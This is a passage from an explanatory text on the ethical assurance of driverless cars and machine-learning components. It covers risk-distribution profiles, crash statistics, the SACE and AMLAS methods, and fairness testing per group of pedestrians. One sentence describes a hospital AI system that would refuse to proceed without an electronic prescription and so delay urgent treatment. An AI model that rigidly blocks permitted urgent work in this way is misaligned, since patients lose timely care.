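| Exposure | Harm to a chosen group | Components that recognise children better, perhaps at the expense of other features |
| Local | Harm close by | Routes that suit the service area, whatever they do to traffic elsewhere |
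| Global | Harm further away | Routes that spare neighbouring areas, but take longer |
| Time-critical | Immediate harm | Fuel that is easier on the lungs, but worse for the climate |
| Long-term benefit | Total harm over many years | An early launch, with more injuries at first |
| Risk causes | Harm from a chosen cause | A component with better security updates, but less accurate diagnostics |
| Fairness in improvement | Every risk, by an equal amount | Similar gains for all road users, even where a larger gain for one group was possible |
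| Fairness in outcome | The highest risks, until all are similar | Priority for pedestrians and cyclists, with little gain for passengers |

A team can combine profiles. To protect economically disadvantaged people, Menon and Alexander suggest combining the exposure and fairness in outcome profiles, and giving priority to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. How someone travels is only a rough proxy for economic disadvantage, since some high earners cycle to work and some people on low incomes depend on taxis.

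The names of the profiles can mislead. Menon and Alexander recommend the time-critical profile, which is supposed to prioritize preventing immediate harm, for developers who want to meet emissions targets. But their example is a fuel that irritates people's lungs now and does less harm to the environment later, which fits the long-term profile better. A reviewer should therefore check the stated trade-off rather than rely on the name. Menon and Alexander leave how to select and combine profiles to future validation.

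The same exposure profile can also lead to very different designs. A developer worried about injuring a child could respond by buying better sensors, or by programming the car to hit an adult instead of a child if it must hit one of them. Only the second option programs the car to select victims in an unavoidable crash, which Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024).

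### Three designs with the same total

An invented example shows how much the choice of profile matters. Suppose that human-driven cars in a city cause 20 serious injuries per 100 million miles: four to people in the car, four to other drivers and 12 to pedestrians and cyclists. Three designs for a driverless car would each reduce the total to 12. They cost the same, and nobody can find a safer design at a reasonable price, so all three are ALARP. The last row of the table shows a fourth possible split.

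| | Passengers | Other drivers | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven cars | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Design A | 1 (75% lower) | 1 (75% lower) | 10 (17% lower) | 12 |
| Design B | 2.4 (40% lower) | 2.4 (40% lower) | 7.2 (40% lower) | 12 |
| Design C | 4 (unchanged) | 4 (unchanged) | 4 (67% lower) | 12 |
| Equal absolute improvement | 1.33 (67% lower) | 1.33 (67% lower) | 9.33 (22% lower) | 12 |

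A manufacturer could advertise any of these designs as "40% fewer serious injuries". Design B gives equal proportional improvement, because every group's figure falls by 40%. Design C gives equal outcomes, and Design A does neither. For equal absolute improvement, the team divides the eight injuries avoided equally among the three groups, subtracting 2.67 from each group's figure.

"Fairness in improvement" could refer to either kind of improvement. Menon and colleagues define it as a similar absolute reduction, while Menon and Alexander describe reducing each group's risk by "a broadly similar amount". Design A avoids three, three and two injuries, which a developer could call broadly similar. It could therefore pass as fair even though it is the design that does least for pedestrians, while Design B, which avoids 1.6, 1.6 and 4.8, would not. The safety case should therefore state the calculation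 as well as the name of the profile.

Equal absolute improvement gives every group the same number of avoided injuries, but raises pedestrians' and cyclists' share of the injuries from 60% to 78%. Equal proportional improvement keeps their share at 60%, which is fair only if the existing division was fair. Menon and colleagues suggest fairness in improvement where one group has a good reason to face more risk, as workers at a nuclear plant do compared with the public. They suggest fairness in outcome where one group bears a disproportionate share without justification. Pedestrians create little of the danger and aren't being transported, so there is a strong case for Design C here. However, it makes other drivers no safer, and under the justice module of the ethics argument the team would have to say what those drivers get instead.

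Even "equal outcome" depends on what the team counts. If ten times as many people walk or cycle near these cars as ride in them, four injuries in each group mean that each pedestrian or cyclist faces a tenth of a passenger's risk. To equalize the risk per person, the team would need to know how many people are in each group and how far they travel.

The ALARP formula also favours one ethical position. Suppose a Design D cost the same as the others and caused three, three and seven injuries, a total of 13. Compared with Design A, it would cause three fewer injuries among pedestrians and cyclists and two more in each of the other two groups. Every group would still be safer than today, but Design D would fail the test because its total is one higher than Design A's. The formula gives every injury the same weight, whoever suffers it, so a team that follows it can consider fairness only among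 designs with the lowest affordable total.

### From a choice to a design requirement

Once the team has chosen, it has to get the choice into the car. Menon and Alexander adapt four principles from a British defence standard on safety arguments:

1. The team defines ethics requirements that are consistent and detailed enough to use.
2. Engineers keep the intent of those requirements as they break them down.
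3. The team shows that the car satisfies them.
4. The car remains safe, and the team finds and mitigates any later behaviour that conflicts with them.

Their argument template turns these principles into claims. The top claim is that the car's behaviour is, and remains, ethically appropriate for its environment. The right-hand column below applies the template to the invented Design C.

| Claim | What the team might supply for Design C |
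|---|---|
| A1: The developers followed engineering ethics | Audit records and evidence of compliance with a professional code |
| B1: The ethics of the car's behaviour are specified and fit local norms | "Pedestrians and cyclists should face no more risk than passengers", with the results of a public consultation |
| C1: The design and risk decisions keep that intent | The fairness-in-outcome profile, then a limit on missed pedestrians and a lower speed near crossings |
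| D1: The car meets the requirements | Test results for pedestrians and cyclists, traceable to the statement in B1 |
| E1: The team handles conflicts that emerge later | Injury figures for each group after every software update |

Claim C1 includes a step that ordinary safety cases leave out. The team first specifies a risk profile for each relevant environment and phase of the car's life, then shows that the design reflects it. A reviewer can start from the speed limit near crossings and find both the ethical reason for it and its drawback, which is slower journeys.

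The defence standard also has a principle about confidence, which Menon and Alexander do not develop because they see no immediate counterpart in ethics, but there seems to be one. A team's evidence about injuries to cyclists will usually be weaker than its evidence about total injuries, because it rests on fewer events. The team should therefore be less confident that it has divided the risk fairly than that it has made the car safer.

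They also accept that no car can be "100% ethical", and interpret the top claim as applying only as far as is reasonably practicable. When they published the template, they had not yet applied it to a working case study. The template gives a team a place to record the choice, but there is no evidence so far that teams who use it choose better.

### Three fleets for one city

Decisions that a company or council makes before anyone writes software determine much of how risk is divided. According to HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, the greatest potential for reducing risk is in the design stage, which begins with the choice of concept. *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023) works through such a choice for a hypothetical city whose council wants to replace its 50 diesel buses with driverless electric vehicles. The diesel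 buses provide about 250,000 passenger-kilometres of travel a day.

The table combines their results. Plus and minus signs show improvements and losses compared with today's buses, and double signs show larger changes. A 0 means no substantial difference. In the last five rows, the first rating is for availability of transport and the second is for autonomy, meaning how much control people have over their travel.

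| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 250 two-seat and 250 four-seat cars | 125 two-seat cars, 125 four-seat cars and 25 buses | 175 eight-passenger shuttles |
| Safety rank | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon footprint per day | 11,250 kg | 21,750 kg | 11,500 kg |
| Bus drivers' jobs | −− | − | −− |
| Maintenance jobs | ++ | + | + |
| Lone travellers | ++ / ++ | + / + | 0 / − |
| Large families | −− / −− | − / − | + / + |
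| Families with a pushchair | − / −− | − / − | + / 0 |
| Disabled people with a parking badge | −− / −− | −− / − | 0 / − |
| Over-60s with a free pass | ++ / 0 | ++ / 0 | + / 0 |

No fleet is best on every measure. McDermid and colleagues find that Fleet C is as good as or better than the others on most measures, setting aside its slightly larger carbon footprint than Fleet A's. They do not formally choose it, because bus drivers would lose their jobs and lone travellers and disabled people would have less control. They suggest retraining the drivers, letting badge holders drive into the centre as before, and adding some small cars for people who want to travel alone. A modified Fleet C is therefore the most likely outcome, but the council would have to assess it again because the extra cars would change its safety and carbon figures.

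The council could also eliminate a fleet before comparing the rest. Fleet B emits an average of 87 grams of carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre, so it would fail a national limit of 50 grams but meet one of 100. Fleet C might fail on autonomy if a woman travelling alone at night couldn't choose who shares her shuttle or which route it takes. In their illustration, McDermid and colleagues assume that all three fleets pass.

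The study uses a footprint of 45 grams per passenger-kilometre for two-seat cars, but its own figures of 60 grams per kilometre and an average of 1.5 occupants give 40. The error slightly overstates Fleet A's emissions but doesn't change the ranking.

A more serious limitation of the safety ranking is that it draws on scores for single vehicles, which don't account for how far each fleet drives. In these illustrative crash-test scores, buses get 18% for protecting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and shuttles get 73%. With 20 people on each bus, Fleet B's buses would drive 5,000 kilometres a day. Small cars averaging at most two occupants would have to drive at least 50,000 kilometres a day to carry the same passengers. The buses could therefore be ten times as dangerous to pedestrians per kilometre as the cars and still injure no more of them. A single rank for each fleet also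 doesn't show whether the people injured are inside or outside the vehicles.

Counting the ratings would be a poor way to decide. Fleet C beats Fleet A on seven of the 14 measures and loses on four, if we treat their carbon footprints as equal. But four of those wins come from the two kinds of family. If the planners had put all families in one group, Fleet C would have had five wins and four losses.

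### Driverless-car injuries by type of road user

Real figures now exist for some of the groups in the invented example. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes its crash record for the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares this record with the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The figures below for all injury crashes are the published rates multiplied by the mileage.

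| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Rear-end collision between vehicles | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| All injury crashes | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |

On this evidence, the overall improvement has not come with more crashes for pedestrians and cyclists as groups. Their crashes fell by more than the average. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis of older data by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, supports the general finding. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. Crashes serious enough to report to the police fell by 68% overall, but the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix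 to 35% in San Francisco. In a small sample from Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In most of them, the Waymo car is probably the one in front. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

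Waymo's published figures are not enough to fill in the table for Designs A, B and C, because Waymo counts crashes by their worst injury, not by the number of people hurt. The figures don't show how many of the 88 rear-end collisions injured Waymo's passengers and how many injured people in the other car. Waymo says the federal crash reports it relies on don't give the number of people injured. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, so some crashes have no passengers to injure. But airbag deployments, which don't depend on anyone being inside, also fell by 82%, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

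The data do not yet allow a separate estimate for deaths, and they cover surface streets but not freeways. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk ones, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. No one can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors because, as IIHS notes, they don't publish their mileage.

A good average for pedestrians could also hide harm to a few of them. Suppose, for illustration, that wheelchair users would have been in one of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes but were in two of the seven that happened. Their risk would have doubled even though there were 93% fewer pedestrian crashes overall. Two crashes would be too few to prove a pattern, so the team would also need to test how well the car detects wheelchairs.

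For this reason, Koopman and Widen argue that a net reduction in harm is necessary but not sufficient. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. People might reject this car even though it saves 900 lives overall. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, similarly recommended avoiding transfers of risk to vulnerable groups. A 2020 report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk than before, and that driverless cars should help to correct existing inequalities. Designs A, B and C all meet the first European recommendation because they raise nobody's risk, but only Design C clearly meets the second.

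Koopman and Widen also warn that a car's other equipment can hide a dangerous computer driver. If a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking and self-driving software together, the car may be safer than older cars even though the software makes it less safe than it would be with a human driver. They call this a *risk subsidy*. A safety case should therefore compare the car with a similarly equipped car driven by a human, as well as with the average car.

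### Harms without a common unit

A sceptic could object that all of this only disguises an arbitrary choice. A city can measure crashes per mile and grams of carbon dioxide, but it has no common unit for comparing them with each other or with a woman's freedom to travel alone. If these values are incommensurable, no calculation can show that one fleet is best.

McDermid and colleagues accept that there is no common unit, but people can still give reasons for a choice without one. The council can reject options that fall below a justified minimum, look for one that is at least as good as the others in every respect, and change the options to remove the worst losses. McDermid and colleagues recommend reflective equilibrium for the choices that remain, as in PRAISE. They regard it as one of the few practical tools available, but their example does not show a group going through the process.

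This reply is sound, but it shifts some of the dispute to what the minimum standards should be. Whoever sets the carbon limit at 50 grams instead of 100 rules out Fleet B before the discussion starts. The safety case should therefore justify each limit separately and show which options that limit ruled out.

### Consent to an imposed risk

Menon and Alexander want developers to tell the public about ethically motivated trade-offs so that people can give informed consent to the risks they bear. They acknowledge that this is difficult because consent requires an accurate view of the risk, and the people most inclined to think driverless cars safer than human drivers are also likely to bear more of the risk, because they have less economic power. Even with an accurate view of the risk, pedestrians have no way to refuse it, while passengers can decline to ride.

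If every pedestrian had to consent, however, nobody could drive an ordinary car either. People accept risks from traffic partly because accountable institutions make the rules and the public can campaign to change them. Information about trade-offs helps people do that, even though receiving it isn't the same as consenting. The argument for letting an authority decide for them is much stronger when the new system leaves no group at greater risk than before. It would be reasonable to make this a minimum requirement, and to require exceptional reasons and compensation for any design that doesn't meet it.

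A company that launches early to save more lives later would have trouble meeting this minimum. Menon and Alexander cite an estimate that introducing driverless cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers would prevent 500,000 deaths over 50 years, compared with a more cautious policy. Early introduction on those terms promises some improvement from the start, but the long-term benefit profile can accept more casualties at first, which they say is not current good practice. People injured in the first year would have been put at risk, without being asked, to save other people decades later.

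### Who has the authority to choose

The developer of a fully driverless car makes nearly all the decisions that a driver used to make, but is not in the car when something goes wrong. The developer also has to please customers, and Menon and Alexander cite a survey in which potential buyers preferred a car that puts its passengers' safety before other people's, which would favour Design A. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) examines the resulting conflict of interest between people in driverless cars and people in human-driven ones, and how different ways of programming the cars would shift risk between the groups. Leaving the decision to the developer would let a company that sells to one group decide how much risk each group bears.

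McDermid and colleagues also think it is too much to expect engineers to be competent to make such decisions or to be responsible for them. They divide the work into three layers, in which governments set laws and limits, managers choose the concept within those limits, and engineers supply the analysis. They even propose that governments produce an ethical assurance case for their own regulations.

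One objection is that politicians make popular choices, and voters may dismiss expert analysis as elitism. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge this problem but answer it only in part, by saying that decision-makers should pay attention to how the public perceives risk. Voters' distrust of experts is a reason to explain the options better, but it does not give a company the right to choose for everyone. One workable division is for a regulator to decide which transfers of risk are unacceptable, and for the developer to choose among the remaining designs after consulting the people affected. The safety case would then name the person who made each decision and the body that authorized them to make it.

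### When the motive is self-interest

Menon and Alexander deliberately let developers record selfish reasons in their template. A company might choose a steady driving style because frequent minor collisions damage its reputation, and accept that the car will occasionally miss an object as a result. A critic could say that recording such motives in an official document makes them seem respectable.

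Recording a motive does not make it acceptable. Under claim B1, the company must still show that the car's behaviour fits the legal, social and ethical norms of the place where it operates. Menon and Alexander expect a case based on self-interest to be comparatively weak, but they add that the behaviour may be acceptable even if the motive is not. If a company chose Design C only for the publicity, pedestrians would be just as safe as if it had chosen the design from conviction. The motive still matters, because a company that protects pedestrians for publicity may stop protecting them once the publicity ends.

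A harder problem is that the company can lie about its reasons, choosing Design A to please its customers but writing "fairness in improvement" in the file. A reviewer could not detect this from the injury figures for Design A alone, and would need to see Designs B and C as well to challenge the claim. Unlike ALARP, an ethical argument should therefore require the company to search for alternatives with a similar total risk and to record who would have been hurt under each design it rejected.

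## Carrying requirements down to the system and its machine-learning parts

Suppose a council decides that pedestrians should face no more risk from driverless cars than passengers do. No single engineer can ensure this, because one chooses the cameras, another decides whether the label on a photograph should include a person's wheelchair, and a third picks one of five trained networks. Each engineer needs a requirement for their own part of the car, and the parts together must meet the council's requirement.

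SACE and AMLAS, the safety methods that supply the lower layers of the BIG argument, cover this work for purpose-specific models. SACE deals with the whole system and AMLAS with a component that uses machine learning. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) leaves ethics to separate guidance and takes the resulting criteria for acceptable risk as an input. AMLAS covers non-safety requirements only if they affect how safe the model's output is. It therefore covers a requirement to detect wheelchair users reliably, because a car may hit someone it fails to detect, but not a requirement to delete pictures of their faces. The team has to carry the deletion requirement down separately, using the same steps.

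### From hazardous scenarios to a safe operating concept

The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The team supports it with one claim about operation inside the intended context and another about operation outside it. The table shows where an ethical requirement can enter each of SACE's eight stages.

| SACE stage | Where an ethical requirement enters | Evidence that returns upward |
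|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Groups and settings that need separate treatment | Validation of the context and scenarios |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Decisions that could harm dignity or fairness as well as bodies | Analysis of each decision, with a review |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Definition of "sufficiently safe" and the system's requirements | Justification for each scenario |
| 4. Requirements for the parts | Each part's share of the requirement | Explanation of why the shares are enough |
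| 5. Design | Backups and monitors that protect each group | Design justification and review |
| 6. Hazardous failures | New harms that the chosen design creates | Safety analysis and countermeasures |
| 7. Outside the context | People left at risk when the system stops or hands over | Trials of boundaries, handovers and fallback behaviour |
| 8. Verification | Separate tests for each group | Test results and proofs |

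The first stage matters because engineers analyse only what the description of the context contains. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driverless shuttle in a pedestrianised area. The description needs to list children and adults separately, not just "people", because they differ in ways that affect safety. The same reasoning supports separate entries for wheelchair users and people with white canes. But each distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, so the team has to limit how many it adds.

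A hazardous scenario has three parts: what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. For example, a car is approaching a roundabout, a cyclist is on the roundabout to the car's right, and the car enters. To find such scenarios, the team lists the actual state of the surroundings, the state the system has inferred and every option open to the system. The inferred state helps to explain a bad decision, but the team leaves it out of the scenario because the cyclist is in danger regardless of why the car enters. The same three parts can describe an ethical hazard, such as when a dressing robot is about to undress its user, the curtains are open, and the robot begins.

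The *safe operating concept* sets out how the system must behave in these scenarios. It defines "sufficiently safe", sets requirements on the system's externally visible behaviour and, if necessary, adds tighter limits for when something has gone wrong. For instance, a shuttle whose long-range sensors fail might continue slowly to a safe place.

Ethical requirements affect the safety case mainly through its definition of "sufficiently safe". The Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Hawkins and colleagues mention the alternative of judging the car in particular scenarios instead of by its overall average, which makes a fair distribution of risk more likely. Under that definition, a good record on motorways can't make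 up for a poor one near wheelchair users at night. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that well-defined baselines make ethical concerns easier to assess consistently. The definition should therefore name a baseline for each group, such as human drivers' record with pedestrians.

Engineers repeat stages four to six at each level of the design. They write requirements for the parts, design those parts, and look for harms that the design introduces. For example, they may choose a camera and only then discover that low, bright sun blinds it and lets the shuttle drift towards the footpath. Hawkins and colleagues insist that someone must both record the link between two requirements and explain why meeting the lower one achieves the purpose of the higher one.

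### Leaving the operating context

A system sometimes leaves its operating context without warning, as when a car meets a flash flood. It has to detect the boundary of that context, often through a proxy. For example, a car permitted to drive only in moderate rain might treat its wipers switching to high speed as a sign that the rain is too heavy. The system then needs a *minimum risk strategy*, such as stopping, returning to familiar conditions or handing over to a person.

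Each of these can shift harm on to someone. When a dressing robot loses power, stopping may be the best way to avoid injury, but it could leave the user half-dressed and cold. If the team treats loss of dignity as a harm alongside injury, the robot needs a way to release the garment and summon someone who can cover the user. Handing over control is not a simple remedy either, as Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers take around 35 seconds to regain stable control of the steering. They also point out that the engineers who judge a risk acceptable seldom bear it themselves, so the basis for the judgement should be written down and communicated to the people who do.

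### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work on a machine-learning component into six stages. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, say the method is mainly for traditional components such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. The method requires extensive paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, lists 34 items of evidence.

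| AMLAS stage | What the team does | Where an ethical requirement enters | Evidence that returns upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Gives the component its share of the system's requirements | Through a requirement already written for the system | Record of the requirements allocated |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable performance and robustness | Minimum detection rate for each group | Expert review or simulation |
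| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks data | Groups and conditions that the data must contain | Validation results, with reasons for any gaps |
| 4. Learning | Trains several models and selects one | Choice between models that favour different groups | Development log and internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data its developers haven't seen, or proves properties of it | Separate result for each group | Verification results and log |
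| 6. Deployment | Installs the model, tests the whole system and plans how to monitor it | Response to errors that fall on one group | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour |

At the scoping stage, the argument for the component includes an explicit assumption that its allocated requirements are correct. If the requirements for the whole car leave out wheelchair users, none of the other five stages is designed to reveal the omission.

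Small wording choices in the second stage have large effects. One example requirement limits the box a detector draws around a pedestrian to at most 10% larger than the smallest box containing "the entirety of the pedestrian". The team must decide whether the pedestrian includes a wheelchair. If not, the car might plan a path that clears a wheelchair user's shoulders but hits the chair's front wheels.

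Data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the need for balance with DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although hospitals would use it for both sexes. Accuracy includes the accuracy of the labels, and they cite a study of retinal images in which one model's errors fell by 30% when its developers replaced labels set by a majority vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication.

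In the fourth stage, a technical decision can also be an ethical one without anyone noticing. Hawkins and colleagues imagine five models that all exceed the minimum accuracy for every type of object, but each is the most accurate for a different type. Choosing the model that is most accurate for cyclists over the one that is most accurate for children affects how risk is distributed between the two groups. The team should apply the risk profile it has already agreed and name whoever made the choice. Otherwise, a developer may simply choose the model with the highest average accuracy.

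Verification has to be independent because developers who see the test images can fix the failures on those images without fixing the general fault. Some properties can be proved mathematically, but they may not be the ones people care about. A proof that a network's answer stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06 is weak evidence of how it will perform in rain. Habli and colleagues describe a more meaningful test from 2021, in which researchers gradually added haze, blur or loss of contrast to images. The network that performed best on clear images was no longer the best as the haze thickened, so a team can't assume that results for each group in good weather will hold in fog.

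### Two worked examples, from 2023 and 2021

Habli and colleagues illustrate SACE and AMLAS with two published examples. Both demonstrate a method, and neither reports results from a system in service.

In the 2023 example, the developers of the wildfire satellite asked how its alert system could cause the emergency services to miss a fire. It could give the wrong location, report too late or fail to detect the fire. The system must therefore locate fires to within 200 metres, report them within three hours and detect at least 95% of those that the instrument captures. A second hazard is that crews go to a fire that doesn't exist and are unavailable for a real one. The limit on false alerts is 52 a month, the average for an existing service. This limit stops developers from reaching 95% by making the detector report almost anything warm.

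These requirements are easy to trace and test, but they don't protect particular communities. Suppose one fire in 20 burns near remote villages where the vegetation looks unlike the training images. The detector could miss all of those fires and still detect 95% of fires overall. The phrase "that the instrument captures" also excludes any fire the satellite fails to image, even though the emergency services would miss that fire too.

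The 2021 example carries requirements down to the training of a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The developers counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses as sudden. They compared the model's recommendations with what clinicians had done in the same 2,160 cases.

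| Policy | Cases with a sudden change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

The developers made two changes. They replaced one of the model's 48 input features, the time step, with the relative change in dose. They also added a penalty to the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

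Here λ sets how heavily a sudden change counts. A change of 0.7 costs nothing, while a change of 1.75 costs λ.

The same figure of 0.75 appears in the hazard, the training and the evaluation, so the three are unusually closely linked. But a model that learned to recommend many changes of 0.74 would appear completely safe on this measure. The modified model still made sudden changes nearly three times as often as the clinicians, and the comparison doesn't show whether patients would have done better. The figures aren't broken down by patient group either, so the 170 remaining cases could be spread evenly or concentrated among, say, patients with kidney disease.

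### A requirement that no group be missed more often

A team can use the same steps for an ethical requirement such as fairness, though neither example began with one. Suppose the people consulted about a driverless car want it not to miss any group of pedestrians more often than the rest. An average detection rate would not show whether the car meets this requirement. If the car passes 1,000 people and detects 970, its overall rate is 97%. But if 100 of them belong to one group and the car misses 20 of those, the rate for that group is 80%. The car misses only ten of the other 900, so it is 18 times as likely to miss someone in the smaller group.

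The following trace is an illustration, based on the AMLAS example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

| Level | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The car does not miss any group of pedestrians more often than the rest | Record of the consultation and the agreed groups |
| System | At 50 metres from a crossing, the car detects people on or near it, including children and wheelchair users, by day and night | Track trials with the complete car |
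| Model | It detects at least 95% of each group, and no group's miss rate is more than twice the lowest | Results for each group from independent testers |
| Data | Every group appears in every lighting condition, from cameras at the car's height, with labels that include mobility aids | Counts for each combination and a check of the labels |
| Operation | The operator investigates every missed pedestrian and looks for patterns by group | Incident log and periodic review |

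The requirement on the model needs both a minimum detection rate and a limit on differences between groups. With only the 95% minimum, the car could pass by detecting 99% of adults and 95% of wheelchair users, though it would miss wheelchair users five times as often. With only the limit on differences, it could miss 20% of every group and still pass. The 95% minimum and the "twice" limit are judgements about acceptable risk, so they need the same justification as any other choice about who bears that risk. Even equal miss rates wouldn't guarantee equal harm, because a collision that bruises an adult may kill a small child.

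To train and test the model, the team may need far more wheelchair users than a random hour of filming would supply, so the data doesn't need to match each group's share of people on the street. The team also has to keep the labels that identify the groups, which can conflict with privacy. It could avoid this conflict by paying volunteers who agree to appear in the test data.

### How many test cases each group needs

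The number of test cases needed depends on the required detection rate and how confident the team wants to be. If a detector finds a proportion p of a group, the chance that it finds all of n independent people from that group is pⁿ. To show 95% detection with 95% confidence, the team needs the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05, which is 59. If the detector finds all 59 people, the result supports the claim, because a detector that finds fewer than 95% of the group would do this less than one time in 20. Showing 99% detection with the same confidence requires 299 cases.

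If the test allows some misses, it has to be larger:

| Misses allowed | Cases to support 95% detection | Cases to support 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These are minimums for each group, and a larger test is often wiser. A detector that really finds 99% of wheelchair users has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss. Its chance of passing the test with 124 cases and two permitted misses is 87%. The team has to choose the test beforehand, because the calculation no longer holds if the team keeps adding cases until the detector passes.

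The 59 cases must also be independent. A video camera that records 30 frames a second produces 59 pictures of one wheelchair user in about two seconds, but together they count as one case. The test needs different people, wheelchairs, streets and days, chosen to resemble the conditions in which the car will operate. A reviewer should not accept 59 clean results from a single afternoon in the company car park.

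### When groups intersect

Good results for each group separately can hide a failure for people who belong to more than one group. Suppose a tenth of the wheelchair users in a test are children and the rest are adults. If the detector finds 99% of these adults and 60% of these children, its detection rate for wheelchair users is 95.1%, which is above the minimum. The detection rate for all children could also look good, since few children use wheelchairs.

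Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three age bands, three kinds of mobility, three ranges of skin tone and three levels of light make 81 combinations. Even with no misses, supporting 95% detection in each takes 59 cases per combination, or 4,779 in total, and supporting 99% takes 24,219 in total. A detector that found 99% of people would miss about 48 in the smaller test, so it would almost certainly fail in at least one combination. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example for road signs, in which 43 signs, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. One picture of each might be a sensible aim for coverage, but 59 of each would take nearly a million pictures.

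The team therefore has to choose which combinations to test fully. It can prioritize those where a miss would do the most harm or where the people consulted expect trouble, and stage trials for those that are rare on the street. It can also search the data for combinations it overlooked. Habli and colleagues describe a 2021 method that scores how common each sample is, because the model is more likely to misclassify unusual ones. Developers examine the unusual samples for shared features, then collect or generate more like them. The method can reveal a group that nobody thought to list, but only if the data include at least a few of its members.

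For the remaining combinations, the safety case should claim no more than the data support. If the system detects children in wheelchairs at night in all twelve test cases, that supports a claimed detection rate of only 78% at 95% confidence. If that is too low, the team can restrict where the car operates, reduce its speed or add another means of detection. Merging these children into a larger group would raise the reported rate but would not make them safer.

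### Requirements for staff, procedures and architecture

Some of these remedies and many ethical requirements lie outside the model. AMLAS lets a team reduce the demands on a model if other equipment or a person can catch its mistakes, but the team must then show that the equipment or person does catch them.

The usual equipment is a *runtime monitor*, a separate device or program that checks a component while it is working. In an example from Habli and colleagues, a neural network stabilises a drone, and a monitor can block abnormally large changes of direction before they reach the propellers, or switch to a simpler conventional controller when performance drops. Monitoring an image classifier is harder, because the monitor has no correct answer to compare with the classifier's. A talk listed as UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*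 (2026) describes using AMLAS alongside health monitoring and watchdogs, monitors that react when a component stops responding. The checks become stricter as humans supervise the system less closely.

Monitors and backups may protect some groups better than others. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose pedestrian detector has to be 80% accurate but can't achieve this for every video frame, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. If a detector were right 80% of the time and its errors in five frames were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But a model that has never learned to recognise a wheelchair may miss it in all five frames, which would make the majority result wrong too. Voting helps mostly with random errors, so it could raise average accuracy without improving accuracy for the worst-served group. A second network trained on the same pictures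 has a similar weakness. The team should test the combined system on each group before relaxing the requirement on the model.

Requirements for staff need evidence too. If a remote operator must take over when the car's confidence is low, someone must show that the operator can understand the scene and respond in time while watching a realistic number of other cars. People tend to trust automation too much and to lose skills they seldom use. The design may also need to limit alarms. For example, the SACE guidance includes a requirement that an insulin pump's alarms not needlessly distract intensive care nurses from other patients.

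Even when a model meets a requirement, the procedures around it can stop the whole system from meeting it. In one intensive care unit that Habli and colleagues discuss, nurses must have a written prescription before giving a drug by infusion. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to start at once and write the prescription later. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would enforce the written rule but delay urgent treatment. More training data would not fix this, because the fault is in how the hospital has connected the system to its work.

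Meeting a requirement for understandable output depends on both the model and its users. Hawkins and colleagues suggest testing DeepMind's retinal system by showing clinicians its map of the eye without the diagnosis, to see whether they can interpret it. The evidence then includes how well clinicians understand the map, as well as how accurately the software draws it.

### Finding where the intent was lost

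A team can link every requirement to a test and still build a car that doesn't do what people asked for. The table lists common ways this happens.

| What goes wrong | Example | How a reviewer can detect it |
|---|---|---|
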